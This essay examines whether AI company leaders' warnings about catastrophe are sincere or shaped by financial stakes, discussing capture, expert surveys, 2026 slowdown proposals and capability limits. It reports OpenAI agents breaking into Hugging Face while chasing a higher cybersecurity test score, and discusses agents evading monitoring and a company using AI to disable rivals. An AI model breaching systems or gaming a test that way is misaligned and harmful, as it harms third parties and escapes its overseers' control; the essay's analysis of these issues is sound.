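Altman's statements changed as his company grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and he did not mention extinction at all in an essay he published in September 2024. In 2023 he urged US senators to introduce federal licensing for AI, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous"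 for American leadership in AI. Amodei also became more optimistic in public, publishing a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go, though the Future of Life Institute still credited Anthropic in 2025 with discussing extreme risks regularly.

This is what we would expect if a growing stake pushed the stated risk down. But Lovely acknowledges that the leaders may have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing. The warnings of September 2026 also reversed the trend while the companies were worth more than ever. A growing stake can't explain that reversal by itself. Alarm may have become more useful to the companies, or the evidence may have become harder to ignore.

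Financial stakes don't explain every difference between leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, both gain when Google does well. Hassabis often talks about extreme risks, while Pichai told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

### How alarm could pay

Warnings about catastrophic risk may give AI companies publicity, because a system that could threaten humanity also sounds capable enough to be valuable to businesses. Lovely doubts that the companies still need such publicity to attract investors and engineers.

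Critics also say that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that such talk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI systems that help to kill people. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on a present harm. He argues that AI companies stress a future harm to make the present ones look small.

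His evidence is mostly about timing. He writes that American policy documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and September 2023, and it may have alarmed both officials and executives.

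According to Alexander, regulatory capture is the most popular explanation for the leaders' warnings. If a government lets only a few large, trusted companies build powerful AI, those companies lose most of their competitors. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says the companies, while warning about the risk, have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal rules that override state laws. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

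All three requests could be valuable to the companies. But firms that sincerely wanted to slow down together might also need the antitrust exemption, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Since both self-interested and sincere firms might request it, the request is weak evidence of either motive. The exemption's terms would be better evidence, because one that covered only safety measures and required a public official to be present at discussions would be much less useful for fixing prices than a broad one.

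Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article for the website Tom's Hardware, that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so strict rules on who may release a model could remove a serious rival. This competition might explain why the warnings grew louder in 2026, but not why they began, since the leaders were giving them long before Chinese models were a threat.

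Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word, because the companies created the regulations themselves. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses an idea from economics called "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own sales. In the same way, sincere worries about AI can give political cover to large firms that want protection from competition, so this version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying about the danger.

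### Tabarrok, Cowen and the evidence on capture

The economist Alex Tabarrok disputed the capture explanation in a September 2026 post titled "What regulatory capture actually looks like". In "The correct model of AI CEO behavior" (2026), his co-blogger Tyler Cowen agrees that the standard model of capture doesn't apply, but offers a different account of what the leaders want.

Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, Cowen describes an intense rivalry in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won. On this view, the leaders care about safety but care even more about not losing the race. Cowen advises people to watch the companies' spending on computing power, which was still rising in September despite talk of a pause.

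The companies' spending is a good check on their leaders' statements because it costs money. But it doesn't distinguish Cowen's account from the simpler explanation that the leaders want to get rich, since both predict that the companies will keep buying chips. The spending is mainly evidence against the idea that the leaders are so worried that they would rather nobody built the technology.

Companies also don't seem to use alarm as their main argument when they lobby. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is very critical of the industry and treats capture as an emergency. Yet the most common justifications it found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake, which are all arguments for fewer rules. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Lovely calls the first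 real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

A company might still want weak rules in one place and strict ones in another, and its position can change as it grows. Its critics can also have a stake. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry can allege "capture" to defeat a regulation it dislikes. Lovely names LeCun as one of the loudest in accusing AI companies of scaring regulators for gain, and LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which opposed the California bill. David Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump.

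### Alexander's case for sincerity

Alexander thinks publicity, distraction and capture are all clearly false explanations for the leaders' warnings. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about the leaders' past is strong. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion about superintelligent AI destroying humanity, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. A 62-page record of the discussion survives. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman's blog post followed a few months later.

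The leaders can't have invented these early beliefs to sell shares in 2026, but a financial stake may have strengthened or weakened them since. The beliefs may also be why they founded AI companies, because people who expected AI to transform the world had more reason to start one than people who thought AI was a fad. In that case, their warnings would be honest but unrepresentative of what experts in general believe.

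Whether it would make sense for AI companies to exaggerate catastrophic risk depends on what they hope to gain. In 2026, doing so was unlikely to win them friendly regulation from Washington, because the president called the risk to humanity a "HOAX" and showed little interest in new rules. It could also put off customers. But fear might help the companies persuade a later Congress to pass federal rules that override state laws, and such rules would save them a great deal of trouble.

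Leaders' warnings about AI can also be biased without a conspiracy. Suppose a leader gives one speech on the benefits of AI and another on its dangers, and the second brings invitations to brief ministers and a flattering newspaper profile. The leader may give more speeches like it and become surer of the message, without intending to manipulate anyone. Kayser-Bril himself thinks that a secret meeting is unlikely and that executives simply noticed how well the story worked. Alexander's arguments are effective against the claim of a conspiracy, but less so against the claim that rewards gradually shape what leaders say and believe.

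### What surveys of researchers show

Alexander supports his claim about unaffiliated experts with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous survey in the series, which had 2,778 respondents. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

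*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% on its main extinction question and a mean of 16.2%, which a minority with very high estimates pulled up. Amodei's 10–25% is close to the mean but at least twice the median. The phrase "just as concerned" is roughly right for the field as a whole, though many researchers are less concerned than the most worried leaders. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is proportionally much further from the median than Amodei's.

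People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that one such survey overstates the danger. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and self-selection can affect the results a lot. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a very similar question beforehand, their median answer was about 50%.

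Grace answers the objection in the *FAQ* for AI Impacts, which runs the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most tellingly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with so little interest in the topic are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote it. Grace accepts that the 5% figure may be a poor forecast, but it doesn't seem to come from activists.

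Grace also compared researchers by employer, and in 2023 those in industry and those in universities both gave a median of at least 5%. This is some evidence that working in industry does not raise or lower people's estimates, but the two medians could still differ, because only a lower bound is given for each. Most researchers in industry also own far less of a leading AI company than a founder does. Testing the effect of equity itself would require comparing researchers by how much they hold, which none of the surveys did.

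Experts who are independent of the companies may know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning are unfamiliar with the field's central ideas. The people who have studied those ideas most closely often work for the companies, or took up the subject because they were already worried, or both.

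Professional forecasters are another comparison, because they have a record of accuracy to protect. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of past predictions, put the chance at 70%. Such a disaster is far short of extinction, so the result supports only the milder warnings, but it shows that people with no AI company to promote can be at least as worried as the experts.

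### People who gave up equity

Some of the people who issue warnings have left jobs or risked money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Alexander, he probably gave up millions of dollars. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers full-time.

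These departures are much better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's speech, because a person who only wanted money would have stayed quiet. They also weaken the idea that AI companies created the concern about extinction, since Kokotajlo and Coxon had both seen the work from inside and criticized the companies.

Resignations are weaker evidence about the size of the risk. People who think the danger is 80% are far more likely to resign than colleagues who think it is 5%, so the public hears mostly from the most worried. If 1,000 employees know the same facts and five leave in alarm, the other 995 may have been biased by their shares, or may have weighed the evidence and disagreed. Employees who leave because the work seems safe and dull don't get television coverage. As with drug trials, where some results are never published, it would help to know how many cases are missing.

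The companies can benefit even from a resignation. Coxon wanted a pause in development, but the Associated Press reported that the companies used his post to highlight their own safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders just before they sold shares. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause requires a company to give something up, so it is a better answer than another statement, though outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what work continued.

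### How far a statement should move a listener

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether company leaders profit from raising alarm. Suppose a listener thinks a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, then hears what the head of the company says about it. Out of 100 such models, 80 would be safe and 20 dangerous.

If 80 of 100 models are safe and the leader profits only from reassurance, the leader might say "safe" about 76 of the safe models (95%) and 12 of the 20 dangerous ones (60%). Since 76 of those 88 models are safe, hearing "safe" should raise the listener's confidence that a model is safe only from 80% to 86%. The leader would say "unsafe" about the other 4 safe models and 8 dangerous ones, so hearing "unsafe" should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 67%.

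Now suppose the leader also benefits from raising alarm, and calls 50% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones "unsafe". The leader then warns about 10 dangerous models and 24 safe ones, so the same warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only to 29%.

| | Safe models called "unsafe" (of 80) | Dangerous models called "unsafe" (of 20) | Chance of danger after "unsafe" | Chance of danger after "safe" |
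|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reassurance pays | 4 | 8 | 67% | 14% |
| Alarm also pays | 24 | 10 | 29% | 15% |

How strongly a warning suggests danger depends on how much more often the leader says "unsafe" about dangerous models than about safe ones. In the first case, the leader says it about 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 8 to 1. In the second, the figures are 50% and 30%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1, even though the leader warns about more of the dangerous models. The ratios are the same whether the leader is lying or mistaken.

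A real listener doesn't know which case applies. If both seem equally likely beforehand, hearing "unsafe" should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to 39%, nearly double what it was. It should also make the listener 74% sure that the leader benefits from alarm, because such leaders say "unsafe" far more often. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it is no reason to ignore the warning.

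A leader's claim that AI is safe carries little information in either case. A listener who dismisses a leader's warnings because of the leader's financial stake, but accepts the same leader's reassurances, should instead give the warnings more weight because of that stake, and learns almost nothing from the reassurances. People may not make this adjustment unprompted, since clients in Sah and Feiler's experiments gave advisers hardly any extra credit for advice that cost them a bonus.

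### Which way the stake pushes

The direction of the bias depends on what the listener can do with the statement. An investor who hears that a company's product may be catastrophic can sell shares, and a customer can choose another supplier. A legislator can write a rule that hurts the company or one that hurts its rivals. The same leader may therefore have reason to sound calm to investors and customers but grave to legislators. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the danger, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the company thought alarm would sell shares.

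How much weight a warning deserves also depends on what it is about. "AI could one day end humanity" applies to every developer and does little harm to any one of them. "The model we released last week is unsafe" could drive away a company's customers within days. Publicity, distraction and capture could all be motives for the general warning, while the financial stake strongly discourages the specific one. In the example, the 67% applies to a specific warning, and much of what leaders say in public is closer to the 29% case.

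A leader's incentive to warn about catastrophic risk also depends on the remedy proposed. A leader who asks for rules that the company already meets and smaller rivals can't afford stands to gain if the warning is believed, while one who asks for a limit that would stop the company's own next model has much more to lose. A firm that is ahead may welcome strict licensing, while a firm that gives its models away would fear it, so two leaders who privately agree about the danger can have opposite incentives to discuss it publicly.

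On the evidence so far, the AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe probably believe it. Their early statements and the agreement of many independent researchers are hard to explain otherwise. Nobody has measured how a financial stake affects such statements, but it seems to lead most technology companies to play down the risk. At the few companies that lead the field, it may encourage general warnings and discourage specific ones.

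But a leader can be candid about the level of risk and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. Suppose two leaders both say, truthfully, that they see a 20% chance of catastrophe. One closes the company, and the other, believing a rival would be worse, builds faster. Their candour doesn't show which of them has chosen correctly. If Cowen is right, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the world is safest if his own company wins. At most one of them can be correct, and each has reached the conclusion that lets him keep running his company.

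## AI company leaders' judgment that they must act

A leader who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. Deciding to act involves four judgments: that the danger is real, that it calls for drastic action, that the leader's own company should take that action, and that it should do so now. A leader can be right about the danger and wrong about the other three, and the company's stake affects some of these judgments more than others.

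### Four judgments in one decision

For a company known for its caution, the most convenient belief is that AI poses a serious danger that good engineering can control. If AI were harmless, customers and recruits would have little reason to prefer a careful company. If nobody could make AI safe, the careful company ought to close along with the rest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI down, Dario Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may be so, but the position could still be correct. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much less optimistic, and argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that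 making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

People who agree that the danger calls for drastic action can still disagree about whether to stop building powerful AI or try to build it first. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also thinks companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Anthropic could keep developing new models under Amodei's approach but would have to stop, at least for a time, under Lifland's.

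AI company leaders' personal stake is most one-sided when they ask who should build the most powerful AI. A founder who concludes that another company, a government or nobody should build it has to give up money, influence and much of their life's work.

Self-interest could also affect when leaders favor restraint, since building now is profitable and restraint costs a company least if it comes later and applies to everyone. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought it worth slowing down, partly because AI was speeding up AI research. He changed his mind when Anthropic was among the leaders, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep the leaders in front. But self-interest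 doesn't explain his view of a 2023 pause well, because the pause campaigners wanted then would have covered models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have given Anthropic time to catch up.

### Why "better us" is both serious and profitable

Many AI leaders argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company should be among the first. Suppose a careless rival will build it if nobody else does, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a more careful company joins the race, it has an even chance of getting there first, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 14%. The average risk would then be 17%, but competition makes both companies hurry, which adds 2 percentage points whoever wins. The resulting risk is 19%, slightly lower than if the careful company had stayed out.

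Now suppose the careful company is less careful than its founders think, and its true risk is 17%. The average is then 18.5%, and the extra hurry raises it to 20.5%. Joining has made the world more dangerous, although the founders' estimate of their own company was off by only 3 points. In general, joining helps only if

(chance of winning) × (how much safer the company is than its rival) > (risk added by racing)

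The founders' figures give 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is more than 2, while the true figures give 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is less. The founders have to estimate all three quantities themselves, with little data, and they become rich in either case.

Amodei's version of the argument adds that a careful company can lead rivals to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If rivals do become safer, the argument for acting is stronger.

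Amodei concedes that a company can improve its rivals more effectively when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point, because a company that could improve its rivals from second place wouldn't need to push the frontier forward. Amodei can answer that a follower has less influence, but nobody has measured how much less. The "better us" argument is therefore a stronger reason for a company to exist than for it to lead, and leading is more profitable.

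Leaders who argue that someone will build it anyway also help make that premise true, since OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite the other as one of the companies that will. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If that describes the race correctly, a company that stops alone gives up a lot and achieves little. The way out is an agreement that binds everyone, so a leader who sincerely regrets the race should be eager to sign one.

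### What the 2026 proposals cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that companies might have to slow the pace of development, Axios reported. Over the next five months, he and Amodei each made proposals for slowing it. Self-interest is a poor explanation for a proposal that requires its author to give up a good deal and holds rivals back no more than the author.

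Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which exposes it to embarrassment. Amodei gave a good reason for taking that step. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The other steps depend on other people. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes coordination easier to accept but makes his support for it weaker evidence of sacrifice.

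On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve the model's security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other measures. More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work, including several senior people from the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on future ones.

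Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect, because it recurs with each new AI model. If Anthropic kept waiting 14 days each time as AI took over more of the research, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

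Both men may be right, since six weeks can greatly affect a company's position while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The figure of 2 to 3 days also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to keep the model from being stolen. If the extra work prevents a theft, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

Amodei also asked Congress for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would most slow companies whose research relies most on AI, and Anthropic had just said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. He opposed weakening liability and wanted states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which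 doesn't fit some critics' view that the companies warn about AI's risks to escape state laws. His support for export controls on chips is easier to explain by self-interest, because the controls hold back Chinese rivals and do Anthropic little harm.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before companies pass each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, wrote that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People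 must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### The dispute over the yardstick

A limit must apply to something measurable, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

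Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the same measure in another form. He praised the measure as a research tool but argued that it makes a poor limit by itself. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises his three objections.

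The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

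Kaplan has a stake in how a competitor's proposal would restrict his company, but others can test his argument. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, found that among open models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. This supports Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning, though a cap might still slow progress considerably.

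Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are harder to get around than loss, but they leave more room for judgment, so it matters more who makes them.

| Proposal | Cost to the proposer | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Less secrecy, possible embarrassment | None unless governments require them |
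| Anthropic's six-week delay | Part of its lead | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slower use of its best models in research | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Slower research, more oversight | Similar for American companies; export controls hold back Chinese ones |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Published figures that help competitors; later costs depend on the limits | Would first stop whichever company reaches a limit |
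| Kaplan's wider measures | Published Anthropic's loss figures | Would also restrict companies that rely on reinforcement learning |

The measures that clearly required a sacrifice bind only the company that took them, and measures that would bind every company don't exist yet. A sincere company that couldn't force its rivals to stop would act in much the same way as one that wanted to look responsible without falling behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictable rules would also be better evidence of motive, because a company would have to follow them even when doing so was inconvenient.

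Slowing down together isn't necessarily a sacrifice either, because companies that do so spend less on training and can sell each model for longer. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from antitrust law, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit is a real drawback of speaking publicly about a slowdown.

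Amodei also defends Anthropic by pointing to earlier sacrifices. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026) in *"I take responsibility"*. These choices count in his favour, but he picked the examples and may have left out cases in which Anthropic put revenue first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

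### Sincere rivals

Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk sincerely distrust one another. He says they already have plenty of money and care more about power, meaning the ability to achieve their ends. He would believe them when they claim altruistic motives, even though selfish motives would favor the same actions.

If AI company leaders believe that winning is best for both the world and themselves, they are in a bad position to notice their own bias. They never have to choose between the two, so they don't get the warning that people can feel when their interests conflict with their principles. In the experiments with paid advisers, those who knew about the commission before they compared the investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid it. AI company leaders are in a similar position, because they have known from the start which answer keeps them in charge.

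They also see different evidence about their own companies than about their rivals. Amodei can watch his own staff argue about safety, but he learns about OpenAI mostly from its products and accidents. The reverse is true for Altman, so each could honestly conclude that his own company is the careful one. Leaders can resist this conclusion, and Amodei partly did when he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

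Cowen isn't alarmed by the rivalry and would like all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level, so that no leader could act on a mistaken belief that he alone can be trusted. People who worry most about accidents might object that a close race leaves less time for safety work. These two dangers call for different remedies, and a leader may find it easier to worry about the danger his company can solve by winning.

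### Using AI to stop rivals

The judgment "we must act" is most dangerous when it leads to decisive action, a step one company takes to end the danger for everyone. Amodei and Altman have instead asked for laws and shared limits. But models can already break into hardened test networks, so a company might one day be able to disable the computers its rivals train on.

Suppose the leader of an AI company believes that a careless rival is two months from building an AI that nobody can control. Shutting down the rival could save everyone if she is right, but if she is wrong, she has attacked a competitor and taken control of the most powerful technology in the world for no good reason. Nobody can check afterwards whether she was right, because she acts the same way in both cases and the rival's model doesn't exist.

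The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of companies that could act. If no action is needed, but five leaders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If their financial stakes raise each leader's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one acts rises to 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The leader who acts will tend to be the one who has most overestimated the danger or their own trustworthiness, even if the other four are careful.

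### How favourable the conditions are to bias

Experts with a stake tend to judge better when they make similar judgments often, get quick feedback, and face people who can check their work or go elsewhere. Some of these conditions hold when a leader decides whether to delay one model. Anthropic, for example, releases several models a year, and outsiders test many of them. Almost none of the conditions hold when a leader decides whether to slow the whole industry or stop a rival.

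AI company leaders make these decisions only once, so they can't learn from a string of earlier mistakes. They also get poor feedback. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He deserves credit for giving dates, but if September 2027 passes quietly, it will be hard to tell whether he was too gloomy or the companies prevented the problem by slowing down.

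Near misses do provide some feedback, and the Hugging Face attack seems to have changed what both Altman and Amodei thought companies should do, despite their financial stakes. But an accident is better evidence about whether a danger exists than about which company should respond to it.

The evidence is also ambiguous, and the companies keep much of it secret. A leader has to rely on hints and rumours to estimate how far ahead a rival is, while outsiders can't see most of what the leader knows about their own models. Embedded evaluators could improve this condition more quickly than any of the others, though an evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell its leaders how careful OpenAI is.

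Finally, the people affected by these leaders' decisions can't opt out of them. A house buyer who distrusts an agent can walk away, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe or a slowdown in AI development. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a needless slowdown could mean that other patients also die before a cure is found.

### Four replies

Defenders of the leaders can correctly reply that an argument's merits don't depend on who makes it, so "better us" can't be rejected just because it is profitable. Judging an argument on its merits works best when others can check the premises, as Ivanov did with part of Kaplan's critique. But the conclusion that Anthropic should lead depends on how careful Anthropic is compared with its rivals. The leaders' estimate of that may be self-serving even if their logic is sound, and anyone without inside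 access has to take much of it on trust.

Insiders also know the most about the models, so a panel that excluded everyone with shares in an AI company would lose many of the people best able to recognise a dangerous result. That is a good reason to hear their evidence and to give outsiders the same access, but a weaker reason to let insiders decide alone, because someone can understand how a model works without knowing who should control it.

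Governments and critics also have stakes. A government may want AI for its military or fear losing to China, and forecasters who have predicted disaster have a reputation to defend. Lifland supports a government power to block models, despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he thinks it is better than trusting the companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. If everyone has a stake, agreement between people with different stakes is the most useful evidence. Amodei and Lifland both support mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, so we can be more confident in those measures. They disagree about a pause, where their interests also differ most.

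Financial interest may bias an AI company leader against drastic action as well as toward it. An executive who does nothing keeps selling, and most technology companies seem to gain from playing down the dangers of their products. If the public treated every call for drastic action as self-serving, it would dismiss even a leader who wanted to shut down his own product. A leader who wants to stop his own company therefore deserves more belief than usual, and one who wants to stop every company but his own deserves less.

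### Exclusion, discounting or confirmation

The evidence supports keeping leaders from being the only judges of their own case, but it gives little support for excluding them from the debate. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. AI companies could similarly supply the models and expertise while someone else chose the evaluators and decided whether the evidence was good enough.

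It is reasonable to discount what leaders say, but only roughly, because nobody has measured the bias in AI companies' judgments and its direction varies. The same discount would not suit every claim. A listener might accept a leader's specific warning about the company's own model almost fully, discount the claim that the company's safeguards are adequate, and discount most heavily the claim that the company should be the one to lead.

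Outside confirmation has the best support, because it doesn't require anyone to guess the size of the bias. It works less well for questions nobody can test, such as whether a rival is trustworthy. The more a decision affects people who can't refuse it, the more confirmation it needs. A company can reasonably decide alone to delay its own model by six weeks, but it should need agreement from people with nothing to gain before it disables a rival's computers.

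A leader who says there is no time to ask for consent may be right, since AI is advancing fast and a real emergency might last only days. But a financial stake can also distort a leader's judgment of urgency, and a leader who is mistaken about the danger will probably be mistaken about the deadline too. Companies can prepare by giving evaluators access before an emergency and agreeing in advance on who must consent, so that asking takes hours instead of months.
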